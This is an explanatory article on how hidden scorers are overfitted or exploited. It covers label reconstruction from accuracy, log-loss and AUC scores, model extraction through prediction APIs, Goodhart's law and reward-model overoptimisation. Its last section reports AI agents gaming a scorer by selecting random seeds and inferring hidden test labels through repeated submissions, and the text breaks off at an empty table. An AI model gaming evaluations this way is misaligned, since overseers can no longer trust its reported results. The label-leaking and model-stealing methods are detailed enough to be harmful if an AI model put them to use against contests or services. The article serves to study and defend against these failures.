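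Each time the explorer reached a new best score, a second agent read the explorer's notes and condensed the method into a prompt of at most 64 or 32 tokens (words or fragments of words). One prompt for film reviews named a small pretrained language model and a handful of training settings. A new "reproducer" agent then received the prompt and the training data, but had no access to the explorer's code or the validation set. Of 41 record-setting models, reproducers matched 38 to within 5% at either prompt length. The three failures were on ImageNet and CIFAR-10.

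The prompts carried information, since reproducers without one did only about as well as the explorer's first attempt. On WikiText-103, where the explorer had made about 30 unusual design choices, a prompt of 16 tokens was enough to preserve its performance, but eight tokens were not.

In the second experiment, the explorer received a single bit per submission instead of a score, showing whether the new model had beaten the best so far. On all eight datasets, explorers with this feedback matched or slightly exceeded the holdout performance of those with full scores. This supports the idea that following only the leader is enough to make progress, but it doesn't establish that human developers restrict themselves in that way.

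In the third experiment, Bertran and colleagues tried to cause overfitting. They told explorers to maximise the validation score above all else and gave them the validation cases with their labels. On several tasks they also shrank the validation set, from 5,000 images to 200 for CIFAR-10, and on two they added wrong labels. The explorers then trained on the validation data. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result, a gap as wide as 88% against 80%. Reproducers with 128-token prompts failed to match the explorer at all 38 of these checkpoints. They also failed at six of the other 64, which were false alarms.

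The short-description explanation passed a test that it could have failed, since the inflated results did not survive compression and the honest ones mostly did. Several cautions apply, though:

- The formal guarantee is loose. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 20,000 validation cases, the bound for a 32-token prompt allows a gap of almost ten points. It also covers only the reproducer's model, not the explorer's.
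- The 5% tolerance is wide. A reproducer at 90% would count as matching an explorer at 94%, so the comparison would miss overfitting as mild as Kaggle's.
- Claude is not a sleeping referee. It learned from text written long after most of these datasets came out, and it may know which methods do well on them. For several datasets, the validation and holdout sets are halves of one public test set, so prior knowledge could raise both scores without opening a gap between them. The synthetic gene data avoid this problem, and reproducers matched the explorer there every time.
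- The third experiment changed the instructions, the access and sometimes the data all at once. Every exploit relied on reading the validation cases, so the 38 checkpoints say little about how far an equally determined agent would get with scores alone.

### Where the reassurance applies

The good record comes from people and agents who were searching in ordinary ways for a better model, usually with one headline score to guide them and no plan to exploit the test set. The size of the test set also mattered. Roelofs and colleagues suggest 10,000 cases as a reasonable minimum for protection against adaptive overfitting, though they base this only on contests scored by accuracy. None of the factors behind the good record would stop an optimiser that ran the majority-vote attack. The Kaggle comparison and the agents' holdout sets measure only the sampling gap, so neither could reveal a proxy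 gap.

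## How scores reveal hidden answers and hidden rules

The majority-vote attack raises a score without identifying any answer with certainty, whereas reconstruction recovers the whole answer key. Each exact score gives an equation in which the hidden answers are the unknowns, and with enough equations only one answer key fits.

Take a test of three yes-or-no questions whose correct answers are yes, no and yes. An optimiser that knows nothing about the subject could proceed as follows:

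| Submission | Number right | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| no, no, no | 1 | Two of the answers are yes |
| yes, no, no | 2 | The score rose, so the first answer is yes |
| no, yes, no | 0 | The score fell, so the second answer is no |
| no, no, yes | 2 | The score rose, so the third answer is yes |

An optimiser can always recover n yes-or-no labels with n + 1 submissions, by submitting a baseline and then changing one answer at a time. It can skip the last submission because the baseline score gives the total number of yeses. The method also works with three possible answers. Changing a guess from A to B raises the score if the answer is B, lowers it if the answer is A and leaves it unchanged if the answer is C.

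With few submissions, this is a worse way to cheat than the majority vote. On the earlier test of 10,000 questions, 1,000 submissions would reveal about 1,000 answers, and guessing the rest would give a score of about 55%, against 60% for the vote. With 10,000 submissions, this method would do better, because the optimiser would have the whole key, while the vote would reach only 79%.

### The minimum number of queries

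Changing one answer at a time wastes most of the information in a score. A test of n questions has n + 1 possible scores, so each score carries at most log₂(n + 1) bits. *Optimal schemes for combinatorial query problems with integer feedback* (2022) applies the same kind of count to a family of puzzles by dividing the logarithm of the number of possible secrets by the logarithm of the number of possible replies. A key of 1,000 random yes-or-no labels contains 1,000 bits, and a score out of 1,000 carries at most 9.97, so no method is guaranteed to recover the key in fewer than 101 queries.

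To get near that minimum, the optimiser has to change many answers at once and solve for them together. Five labels, for example, need only four submissions:

1. Answer no to everything. The score gives the total number of yeses.
2. Answer yes to questions 1, 2 and 4, and no to the rest. Comparing this score with the first gives the number of yeses among those three questions. Call it a.
3. Do the same with questions 1, 3 and 4 to get b.
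4. Do the same with questions 2, 3 and 4 to get c.

If a yes counts as 1 and a no as 0, a + b − c equals twice the first answer plus the fourth. The result is 0, 1, 2 or 3, and each value fits only one combination of those two answers. The optimiser can then get the second answer from a, the third from b and the fifth from the total.

Mathematicians know this as the coin-weighing problem, which involves finding counterfeit coins by weighing groups of coins on a spring scale. According to *Finding Weighted Graphs by Combinatorial Search* (2012), Erdős and Rényi proved in 1963 that, among n coins, about 2n/log₂ n weighings are necessary and about 3.17n/log₂ n are enough. For 1,000 labels, that is about 200 and 320, ignoring terms that matter less as n grows. The necessary number is about twice the simple bit count because scores on random labels bunch around 50%. A typical score on 1,000 questions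 carries about six bits of a maximum of about ten, and this fraction falls towards half on larger tests. The survey *Group Testing* (2019) also gives a leading factor of 2 for the optimal number of tests in a related problem, where the items to find are a small minority.

Recovering the key from such scores can also be quick. *Optimal multiclass overfitting by sequence reconstruction from Hamming queries*, which likens the problem to the board game Mastermind, credits Bshouty with an efficient method for yes-or-no labels in 2009. At the lower figure, about 1,500 exact scores would be enough to recover the whole key to a 10,000-question test.

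### Metrics that leak faster

Accuracy gives every correct answer the same weight, so a score reveals how many answers are right but not which ones. Some other metrics let the optimiser give each question a different weight. Log-loss is the most vulnerable of these. Entrants submit a probability for each possible answer, and the scorer averages −ln(p) over the test questions, where p is the probability assigned to the correct answer.

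Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues (2021), in *Label Inference Attacks from Log-loss Scores*, showed that a single log-loss score can encode the entire answer key. Their method gives each question its own prime number q and submits q/(1 + q) as the probability of a yes. For the three-question test above, the primes 2, 3 and 5 give probabilities of 2/3, 3/4 and 5/6. The correct answers are yes, no and yes, so the scorer computes

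log-loss = −⅓ × ln(2/3 × 1/4 × 5/6) = −⅓ × ln(10/72) ≈ 0.658.

The optimiser reverses the calculation: 72 × e^(−3 × 0.658) = 10. The only way to make 10 from these primes is 2 × 5, so this one query reveals that the first and third answers are yes and the second is no. With only three answers, the method would still work if the scorer rounded the result to 0.7, because the eight possible keys all give different scores to one decimal place.

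The method needs more precision on longer tests. There are 2ⁿ possible answer keys for n labels, and a single score can distinguish them only if it has at least 0.3n digits, or about 300 digits for 1,000 labels. Double-precision arithmetic gives only about 16 digits. When Aggarwal and colleagues tried the attack at that precision, one query recovered every label on tests of up to ten questions, but the method failed completely on tests of more than 47.

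The remedy is to infer a few labels per query and hold the other predictions fixed. Inferring five labels per query, Aggarwal and colleagues recovered 10,000 labels without error, and on a real set of 25,000 film reviews the calculation took about 53 milliseconds. They had not tried to minimise the number of queries, but 2,000 queries for 10,000 labels is still more than the roughly 1,500 that the coin-weighing formula gives for plain accuracy. Limited precision can therefore remove much of log-loss's advantage.

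### An attack on a real contest

An earlier version of the attack worked on Kaggle. *Climbing the Kaggle Leaderboard by Exploiting the Log-Loss Oracle* (Whitehill, 2017) describes entering a contest to sort cervical scans into three categories. During the first stage, Kaggle allowed five submissions a day and returned the log-loss on all 512 test images, without noise.

Whitehill inferred the labels from the scores without training a classifier. In each query, he submitted carefully chosen probabilities for a few images and gave every image he had not yet reached a probability of one third for each category. He then searched for the combination of labels that matched the returned score. He began with one image per query to check his code, then moved to four and later to six, which allows 729 combinations. Seven images allow 2,187 combinations, and he could not find probabilities that kept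 their scores far enough apart. Kaggle often forbids probabilities below about 10⁻¹⁵ in its contests, which limits how widely the scores can spread.

After 98 rounds he had all 512 labels, a log-loss of 0.00000 and fourth place out of 848. Recovering the labels from an accuracy score by changing one answer at a time would have taken about 100 days at five submissions a day, longer than the contest lasted. He kept his perfect score for about two weeks into the second stage, where the leaderboard still used the same 512 images. The final ranking used a larger test set, and he fell to 225th because he had only guesses for the other three-quarters of it.

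### What one AUC score reveals

The AUC, another common contest metric, depends only on how an entrant ranks the cases. If every positive case is paired with every negative case, the AUC is the share of pairs in which the positive case ranks higher. *Exploiting an Oracle that Reports AUC Scores in Machine Learning Contests* (Whitehill, 2015) gives an example in which an entrant assigns four cases probabilities of 0.5, 0.6, 0.9 and 0.4. An AUC of 0.75 would show that the first and third cases are positive and the other two negative, because no other answer key produces that score. A perfect AUC of 1 would reveal less, because three different answer keys fit it.

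An entrant with a high AUC can also use it to work out some of the answers on larger tests. Suppose a test has 45 negative and 55 positive cases, the entrant knows these totals, and the AUC is 0.985. Then the seven lowest-ranked cases must all be negative. A positive case among them would rank below at least 38 negative ones, and 38 wrongly ordered pairs out of 2,475 would lower the AUC to 0.9846. By the same reasoning, the 17 highest-ranked cases must all be positive.

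An AUC score on this test has 2,476 possible values, compared with 101 for accuracy, so it can carry more information. But AUC scores are harder to use. Whitehill proved that the number of answer keys consistent with any AUC strictly between 0 and 1 grows exponentially with the size of the test, and his brute-force search through them was practical only for very small tests. Even a small gain can still matter in a contest, since the top two entrants in KDD Cup 2015, a data-mining competition, were only 0.0003 apart.

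### Recovering a scoring rule

The same algebra works on a fixed rule, except that the unknowns are now the rule's weights. Imagine a lender that scores applicants by the formula

score = 500 + 2 × income − 3 × debt,

with both amounts in thousands. Someone who can submit invented applications first enters zero for both and gets 500. An income of 10 with no debt gives 520, so each thousand of income is worth two points. A debt of 10 with no income gives 470, so each thousand of debt costs three. A linear rule with d inputs has d weights and one constant, and d + 1 suitable queries give exactly enough equations to find them.

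Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues used this method in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), when companies had begun to sell access to prediction models by the query. Many of the models were logistic regressions, which calculate a linear score s and return the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). An attacker can recover the score from the probability, since s = ln(p/(1 − p)), so each query gives a linear equation in the model's parameters. Across a range of public datasets, the attack needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input tested. An attack would have cost less than ten cents at Google's prices. No query depended on an earlier answer, so an attacker could send them all in one batch.

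Other kinds of model took more work. Copying a small neural network with 2,225 unknown weights took 11,125 queries, and the copy agreed with the original more than 99.9% of the time. Decision trees, which sort cases through a series of questions, do not give equations, so the attackers used the precise confidence value returned with every prediction to recognise which branch of the tree an input had reached. They used 1,150 queries to BigML, a commercial service, to copy a tree trained on German credit records. In all these tests, the researchers had trained the target models themselves.

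An attacker who has copied the rule is no longer limited by the query budget, because they can try a million changes on the copy and submit only the best. Tramèr and colleagues warn that this could help people evade spam and fraud filters.

Yes-or-no feedback slows the attack because each reply carries only one bit. If the lender approves everyone who scores at least 540 and reveals only its decisions, the attacker has to search by repeated halving, which takes 20 queries to narrow an interval to a millionth of its width. The search finds that the lowest acceptable income is 20 with no debt and 35 with a debt of 10, and these two points fix the whole boundary between approval and refusal. With 40 inputs, such a search would take about 800 queries, compared with 41 if the lender returned exact scores. It also cannot recover the scale of the weights, since doubling every weight and the cut-off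 would leave all the decisions the same. Tramèr and colleagues matched label-only models on more than 99% of inputs, but for some model types they needed up to 100 times as many queries as with exact outputs.

### Larger models since 2016

Cryptographers took up the task of recovering a network's weights from its outputs because it resembles recovering a secret key from a cipher. Much of their work concerns ReLU networks, in which each neuron computes a weighted sum and outputs it, or outputs zero if the sum is negative. Such a network is linear within each small region of its input space, and its slope changes at the borders where neurons switch on or off. An attacker who finds enough points on one neuron's border can solve for that neuron's weights, then repeat the process layer by layer.

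Recovering a network's hidden weights at first required its raw numerical outputs. *Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2024) reports that earlier papers had described returning only the predicted label as a defence, and tries to break it. Labels still reveal information about the weights, because the boundary between "dog" and "cat" bends wherever a neuron switches on or off. In 2025, Carlini and colleagues published a label-only method that, by their analysis, requires effort that grows only polynomially with the number of neurons and layers.

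Ito, Miura and Todo (2025), in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?*, found that neurons that are almost always on can obstruct extraction. An attacker rarely sees them switch, although their weights still affect the output. In deeper layers, the number of queries needed to observe a switch can grow exponentially. Ito and colleagues instead infer the missing weights from neurons in the next layer. The recovered network may differ from the original, but it behaves identically as long as those neurons stay on.

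The same team went on to copy trained networks from labels alone in *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (Ito, Miura and Todo, 2026). The networks had learned to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing, and were tiny, with four or six hidden layers of 16 neurons each. The copies gave the same label as the originals more than 98% of the time, when tested on 100,000 random inputs rather than real pictures. The attack assumes that the attacker knows the network's layout and can submit any numbers as inputs, and that the network is fully connected and calculates with high precision.

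Other researchers are relaxing some of these conditions. In *Extracting CNNs in the Unknown-Architecture and Feedback-Agnostic Setting*, Liu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested convolutional networks, which are common in image recognition, and recovered the layout of every one with only a few additional queries. *Algebraic Cryptanalytic Extraction on Hard-Label Neural Networks* (2026) reports speeding up label-only attacks by several orders of magnitude. These results undermine the idea that hiding the numbers is enough to hide the rule, though they don't make it practical to copy a large modern model exactly.

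### What makes reconstruction harder

Coarse feedback raises the minimum number of queries. A pass-or-fail verdict carries at most one bit, so recovering 1,000 random labels takes at least 1,000 verdicts. Rounding hides the effect of single answers only until the optimiser finds a submission just below a rounding step. On a test of 10,000 questions scored to the nearest whole percent, changing one answer moves the true score by a hundredth of a percentage point, which usually leaves the displayed score unchanged. Just below a rounding step, however, correcting any one answer raises the displayed score, so the optimiser can again determine about one answer per query.

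When scores are noisy, the optimiser needs more evidence for each conclusion. If the owner of that test adds fresh random noise of about one point to every score, someone who changes one answer at a time would have to repeat each comparison roughly 10,000 times before averaging reduced the noise to the size of the effect. Submissions that change many answers at once need far fewer queries, because each score then carries information about every label. Noise of that size also doesn't stop the majority-vote attack.

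Log-loss is a special case because an entrant can submit probabilities so close to 0 or 1 that a wrong answer changes the score by more than the noise. Aggarwal and colleagues recovered 12 labels from one query with noise of up to 0.01, and six labels with noise of up to 1. In *Reconstructing Test Labels from Noisy Loss Functions* (2021), Aggarwal, Kasiviswanathan and colleagues extended the result to many other loss functions and any level of noise, still with a single query. Such attacks depend on extreme predictions and very high precision. If probabilities must stay at least 10⁻¹⁵ away from 0 and 1, one label out of 10,000 can change the average by at most 0.0035, so noise of 0.01 would hide that change in a single score.

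Interactions between inputs add unknowns to a rule. With 20 yes-or-no inputs, a linear rule has 21 unknowns. If every pair of inputs can also have a joint effect, the rule has 211, and if any combination can, it has 2²⁰, or more than a million. An attacker who assumes the wrong form for the rule will copy it incorrectly, although extra queries can expose the mistake.

The attacks on prediction services also relied on choosing inputs freely. A real borrower can't set income to zero to see what happens, and often can't change one thing without changing another. If every extra 10 of income comes with an extra 5 of debt, the lender's score in the example above rises by five points each time. Repeating such queries only gives the same equation again, so the borrower never learns the separate weights of income and debt. A borrower who only wants a higher score may not need the weights, because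 knowing that this change helps is enough.

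## Why fresh test data does not cure a badly chosen score

Fresh test cases expose submissions that scored well by luck or by reconstructing the answer key, but they don't expose a score that rewards the wrong thing. To isolate the proxy gap, suppose the owner has unlimited test cases. The owner then knows every submission's population score exactly, so there is no sampling gap.

### The best of 1,000 candidates

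Imagine a contest for essay-writing programs, in which an automatic grader marks each program's essays on many topics and gives extra credit for long words. Each program has a value, which is how good its essays really are, and the grader adds an error to it:

score = value + error.

Suppose that value and error are independent and that each follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. As noted earlier, the best of 1,000 draws is about 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning program scores about 3.24 × 1.41 ≈ 4.6.

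Value and error vary by the same amount, so on average each accounts for half of a given score. In general, when both average zero,

expected value = score × variance of value / (variance of value + variance of error).

The winner therefore has an expected value of about 2.3. The best program in the contest has a value of about 3.2, but the grader usually ranks some other program first.

The winner uses just as many long words on the new topics and scores 4.6 again. If the error had come from a small test set, new topics would have replaced it with a fresh error averaging zero, and the winner's score would have fallen to about 2.3.

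An owner who knows the two variances can correct the estimate by halving every score. *Embedded Agency* suggests a correction of this kind and says it makes this form of Goodhart's law seem the easiest to beat. But halving doesn't change the ranking, so the same program still wins. A longer search still helps, since the top scorer among a million programs would have a score of about 6.9 and an expected value of 3.4.

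### Errors with heavy tails

Some graders' errors are nearly always small but very occasionally huge, for instance when an odd string of characters receives an enormous score. Errors have a heavy tail if the chance of one exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential decay as that size grows.

A score of 10 could come from a program with a value of 5 and an error of 5, or from an average program with an error of 10. If errors are normally distributed, the first is about 70 billion times as likely as the second. If they instead follow Student's t-distribution with three degrees of freedom, a bell-shaped curve with heavy tails, the second is about 20,000 times as likely as the first. The table gives the average score and value of the top-scoring candidate in each case.

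| Candidates | Score, normal error | Value, normal error | Score, heavy-tailed error | Value, heavy-tailed error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 3.0 | 0.82 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 6.6 | 0.72 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 14 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 140 | 0.03 |

With the heavy-tailed error, the top-scoring program of a million candidates has a very high score but is barely better than average. The larger spread of this error explains only part of the loss, because with a normal error of the same standard deviation, the top-scoring program of 1,000 would have a value of 1.6.

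*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves a general version of this result for submissions that score above a threshold. If the error is independent of value and has a sufficiently heavier tail than value does, the expected value of these submissions returns to the average for all submissions as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is light enough and value has no upper limit, their expected value grows without limit instead. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* also finds that the tail of the discrepancy between score and value is decisive, and distinguishes a weak form of the law, in which further optimisation is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm.

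Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in the scores of two open reward models, which learn from human preferences to score a language model's answers. One of them, Starling 7B-alpha, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a chat model, but its scores for 30,000 random strings were harder to classify. The evidence suggests that these models have light-tailed errors, although sampling reveals little about the far end of a distribution.

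Independence is a more doubtful assumption. In an example adapted from Kwa and colleagues, a grader scores programs exactly, except that it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2 to those within one standard deviation of average value. The error averages zero at every level of value and has a light tail. But almost all the highest scorers are near-average programs with large positive errors, and their expected value never exceeds 1, however high their scores go.

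### What more queries do to each kind of failure

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) explains how the regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial mechanisms arise. Extra queries affect each one differently.

The additive model above describes regressional Goodhart. A firm that hires the applicant with the highest test score is also selecting for skill at taking tests. More queries widen the gap between the top scorer's score and value, from 1.1 points among ten candidates to 2.3 among 1,000. If the error is normal and independent, the top scorer's value still rises with more queries.

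Extremal Goodhart could affect a program that learned to score recipes from ordinary cookbooks. A little salt improves most dishes, so the program may give saltier recipes higher scores, and a long search will find dishes too salty to eat. More queries make this worse because they take the search further from ordinary recipes, and value can then fall while the score rises. *Embedded Agency* describes extremal Goodhart as harder to anticipate than regressional Goodhart, because the change in behaviour can be sharp.

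A teacher who raises pupils' marks by altering the marks themselves is an example of causal Goodhart. It depends on what the optimiser changes, so an optimiser that only chooses among finished submissions cannot cause it. Queries make the problem worse indirectly, by revealing which changes raise the score.

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate adversarial Goodhart with a story, possibly untrue, that British authorities in colonial India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding them. A contest entrant who wants only the prize has the same kind of incentive. More queries help the entrant learn what the scorer rewards and then exploit any of the other Goodhart mechanisms.

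### Measuring the peak

Reward models gave researchers a way to measure this failure. Developers usually train a reward model to predict which of two answers people will prefer, then optimise a language model to score well on it. Asking people to judge the results at every stage would be expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore replaced the people with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers, and treated its scores as the aim. They used the gold model to label pairs of answers and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, of 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimised language models against the proxies and recorded both the proxy and gold scores.

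They used two optimisation methods. In best-of-n sampling, the language model generates n answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected. In reinforcement learning, training adjusts the model step by step to produce answers with higher proxy scores.

To measure how far optimisation had moved the language model, Gao and colleagues used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If the original model gives an answer x with probability Q(x) and the optimised one gives it with probability P(x), then

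KL = sum over all answers of P(x) × ln(P(x)/Q(x)).

The KL divergence is zero if nothing has changed, and it grows as the optimised model favours answers that used to be rare. For best-of-n it equals ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 for 100 answers and 10 for 60,000. Gao and colleagues defined the distance d as the square root of the KL divergence and found that the gold score followed two formulas:

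- best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d);
- reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × ln d).

The gold score starts at zero, and α and β are constants fitted separately for each method and proxy. In the best-of-n formula, α is the initial rate of improvement and β determines how quickly improvement turns into harm. The gold score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Doubling the distance takes far more samples, so if the score peaked at 100 answers, it would not return to zero until about 5 million. With reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1).

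The team chose the best-of-n formula using data for up to 1,000 answers, and it still held when they tested it on up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. A language model of 6 billion parameters reached its peak gold score at almost the same distance as one of 1.2 billion, so the bigger optimiser did not exploit the proxy more.

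Gao and colleagues point out that normally distributed, independent error cannot explain the fall, because expected value would then keep rising with the score. They attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart, in which optimisation produces answers unlike those the proxy was trained on. Kwa and colleagues suggest that error and value are dependent, so that features which earn undeserved marks also make an answer worse. The gold model is only a stand-in for what people want, and the experiment could not detect differences between the two.

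### How later work changes the picture

The same rise and fall occurs outside Gao's set-up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that train directly on preferences, with no separate reward model. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose and then fell as best-of-n chose from more answers.

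Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) proved in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* that if the true reward is bounded, its average under best-of-n either moves in one direction as n grows or changes direction exactly once. The average can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise to a peak and then fall, or fall and then rise.

For questions with right and wrong answers, Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, worked out when the turn comes. Suppose a reward model's scores follow one normal distribution for right answers and another for wrong ones. With few samples, the averages matter most, so best-of-n helps if right answers score higher on average. With many samples, the highest scores come from whichever group varies more. If that is the wrong answers, their top scores catch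 up at roughly

n* = exp((difference in averages)² / (2 × (difference in standard deviations)²)).

Suppose right answers score one point higher on average than wrong answers, with a standard deviation of 1. If wrong answers' scores have a standard deviation of 1.3, n* is about 260, but at 1.5 it is only about 7. A small change in the spread of wrong answers' scores can therefore greatly change how much search is safe. The formula gives the rough scale of the best number of samples, not its exact value.

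Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, add a relationship that Gao and colleagues had not pinned down, between the height of the peak and the amount of data behind the proxy. If M comparisons trained the proxy and K is the allowed KL divergence, the best achievable gain is roughly proportional to

√(the smaller of ln M and K).

A developer should therefore let K grow in step with ln M, because letting it grow faster risks overoptimisation. The formula also implies steeply diminishing returns from data. Increasing the number of comparisons from 600 to 300,000 raises the limit set by the data only about 40%.

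Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion parameters, proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, and best-of-n with up to 8,192 answers. When the preference labels had no noise, the square-root formula explained 97% to 99% of the variation in peak gold scores. For the smallest proxy, a formula based on ln M without the square root fitted almost as well, so the slow growth is more certain than its exact shape. The test prompts were new to the proxies, so the limit does not come from reusing prompts.

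Language models now often act as judges, grading answers against a rubric, a written list of requirements. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a judge's score as the true reward plus a bias plus noise. Grading an answer repeatedly would average out the noise but leave the bias, such as extra credit for long or flattering answers.

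Researchers compare the training judge with another judge to detect such a bias. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) does this every 20 training steps, using unfamiliar tasks and a stronger judge from a different model family. A fixed bias would shift a judge's scores by the same amount throughout, so it cannot explain why one judge's scores fall while the other's rise. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a panel of three leading models and counts a requirement as met only if all three agree that it is. But the panel and the training judge use the same rubric, so comparing them cannot reveal whether the rubric omits something important.

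### Why hiding the rule is not enough

An optimiser can exploit an error in the score without knowing about it. Even if the 1,000 essay-writing programs all came from people who had never heard of the bonus for long words, some programs would use more long words than others, and choosing the highest score would favour them. Best-of-n works this way, since it needs only candidates and their scores. The theorem by Khalaf and colleagues covers optimisers with exactly this limited access, and it still allows true reward to fall.

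Hiding the scorer can reduce the damage when it makes the search slower or weaker. With the heavy-tailed error in the table, someone limited to ten candidates ends up with more than twice the value of someone who tries 1,000. Hiding the scorer also rules out methods that use its weights to find changes that raise the score. Kwa and colleagues used such a method on Starling and found a text that their chat model would have produced with a probability of about e^(−1,340), far too low for random sampling to find it. The text scored only about 1.9 points above the chat model's average, which suggests access to the weights gave little advantage in that case.

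Developers can also weaken the search themselves. Khalaf and colleagues soften best-of-n by selecting each candidate with a probability proportional to e^(λ × score). The choice is almost random when λ is near zero and always the highest-scoring candidate when λ is very large. An intermediate λ can keep much of the benefit and avoid the fall. *From Curiosity to Caution* subtracts a penalty from a candidate's score when the reward model is uncertain about it, and accuracy on GSM8K then kept rising with more samples. A contest entrant who cares only about the score has no reason to adopt either method, so an owner would have to limit the search through the query budget.

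Reinforcement learning often includes a penalty on KL divergence from the original model as a precaution. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, this penalty had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. When errors are heavy-tailed, the penalty can fail completely. Suppose a language model learns to give an answer with a score of 1 million once in every 100,000 replies and otherwise behaves as before. Its average score rises by 10, but with the t-distributed error used above, the KL divergence is only about 0.0003. Kwa and colleagues proved that the average score can rise without limit in this way while the divergence shrinks towards zero. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) shows that limiting the Rényi divergence instead prevents unlimited inflation for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

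Restricting the search gives worse results when the errors are benign. If they are normal and independent, going from 1,000 candidates to ten cuts the expected value from 2.3 to 1.1. The best stopping point depends on the properties of the errors, which can't be inferred from the scores alone without further assumptions. Khalaf and colleagues' tuning method needs a sample of true rewards. Yano and colleagues estimate the turning point without knowing which answers are right, but they assume that the scores form two normally distributed groups and that the group with the higher average contains the right answers.

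New judgements of the aim can correct the scorer in a way that new test cases cannot. Gao and colleagues analyse a process in which developers repeatedly collect fresh human preferences on the optimised model's answers and retrain the reward model, which therefore trains on the unusual answers that optimisation produces. If the constants stay the same and the distances add up, splitting a given distance d into k rounds raises the final gold score by β × d × ln k. Even under these assumptions, retraining does not reduce the regressional part of the gap.

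## What AI agents have done with a hidden scorer and many tries

An AI agent can query a scorer continuously and write its own programs to analyse the replies. In the experiments by Bertran and colleagues described earlier, agents that saw only scores did little to inflate them. Other experiments from 2026 had less reassuring results. They differ in what the agents could see, which in some cases included the answers.

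### Nine agents with unlimited submissions

Wen and colleagues ran nine agents, all on Claude Opus 4.6, in their experiment on training a strong language model, the student, with a weaker one as its teacher. The student had 4 billion parameters and the teacher half a billion. On the main task, the student had to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred. With the correct labels hidden and no limit on submissions, the agents received this score for each set of predictions:

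score = (student's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) / (accuracy with correct training labels − teacher's accuracy).

Suppose the teacher gets 60% right and a student trained on correct labels gets 80%. A student that reaches 75% has closed three-quarters of the gap and scores 0.75.

Two of the researchers had spent seven days tuning four published methods and reached 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 in five days, working about 800 hours combined. But the agents had queried the same test set throughout, so 0.97 may overstate the population score.

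The agents enlarged the sampling gap by selecting random seeds, which fix the arbitrary choices in a training run, such as the order of the examples. In the most extreme case, an agent trained models with many seeds, used the model that scored best to train the next generation, and repeated the process.

The agents also reconstructed part of the answer key. An agent would estimate how uncertain its model's prediction was for each test case, pick the five most uncertain cases, and infer their labels by changing one answer at a time. On a test of 1,000 cases, correcting five answers raises accuracy by only half a percentage point, which adds 0.025 to the score in the example above. But the same method would work just as well for many more labels.

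The proxy gap also appeared on two further tasks, where the student had to judge whether a solution to a mathematics or coding problem was correct. In mathematics, the agents noticed that the most common answer was usually right. In coding, they worked out which solutions came from the same language model and which of those groups contained more correct ones. They also wrote tests and ran the code. None of these methods needed the weak teacher, although the research was meant to study learning from one. Methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on Wen and colleagues' second test set, which held harder or differently sourced problems, so testing on new problems would not have exposed them.

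None of the researchers had predicted these behaviours. When they patched the environment, the agents found new ones.

Limiting submissions did not help much either. According to Wen and colleagues, a cap suppressed the behaviours only when it allowed about ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work. Under any practical cap, the agents budgeted their submissions more carefully and continued the same behaviours. They give no figures for this, but it fits how slowly the gain from luck shrinks as submissions are cut. Through luck alone, the best of 1,000 equally good submissions beats the average by 3.24 standard errors, the best of 100 by 2.51 and the best of ten by 1.54. An agent capped at 100 submissions can also easily spare the six or so needed to infer five labels.

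Performance on other problems is a better test of the agents' work. Wen and colleagues took two methods the agents had found on the chat task and applied them to mathematics and coding, changing only the settings. The highest-scoring method worked on both. The other worked on mathematics but failed on coding, because it relied on the strong model's predictions before training, which were much weaker there.

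They then tried one of the top methods at production scale, on Claude Sonnet 4. The best configuration gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect they asked for the larger model's judgements poorly, since they tried only one way of asking. Even so, the methods seem to depend on features of the data and models the agents used to find them.

### Rebuilt targets and lucky runs

*EdgeBench* (2026), from ByteDance's Seed research team, is a set of 134 long tasks in science, software, mathematics and other fields. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours. It can run its own checks locally and submit work to a separate program, the judge, which tests the work on hidden cases and returns a score or more detailed feedback. While building the tasks, the team searched agents' records for scores that did not reflect the intended skill, and stress-tested the tasks to provoke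 such scores.

| Task | What the agent did | Score | Comparison | Failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
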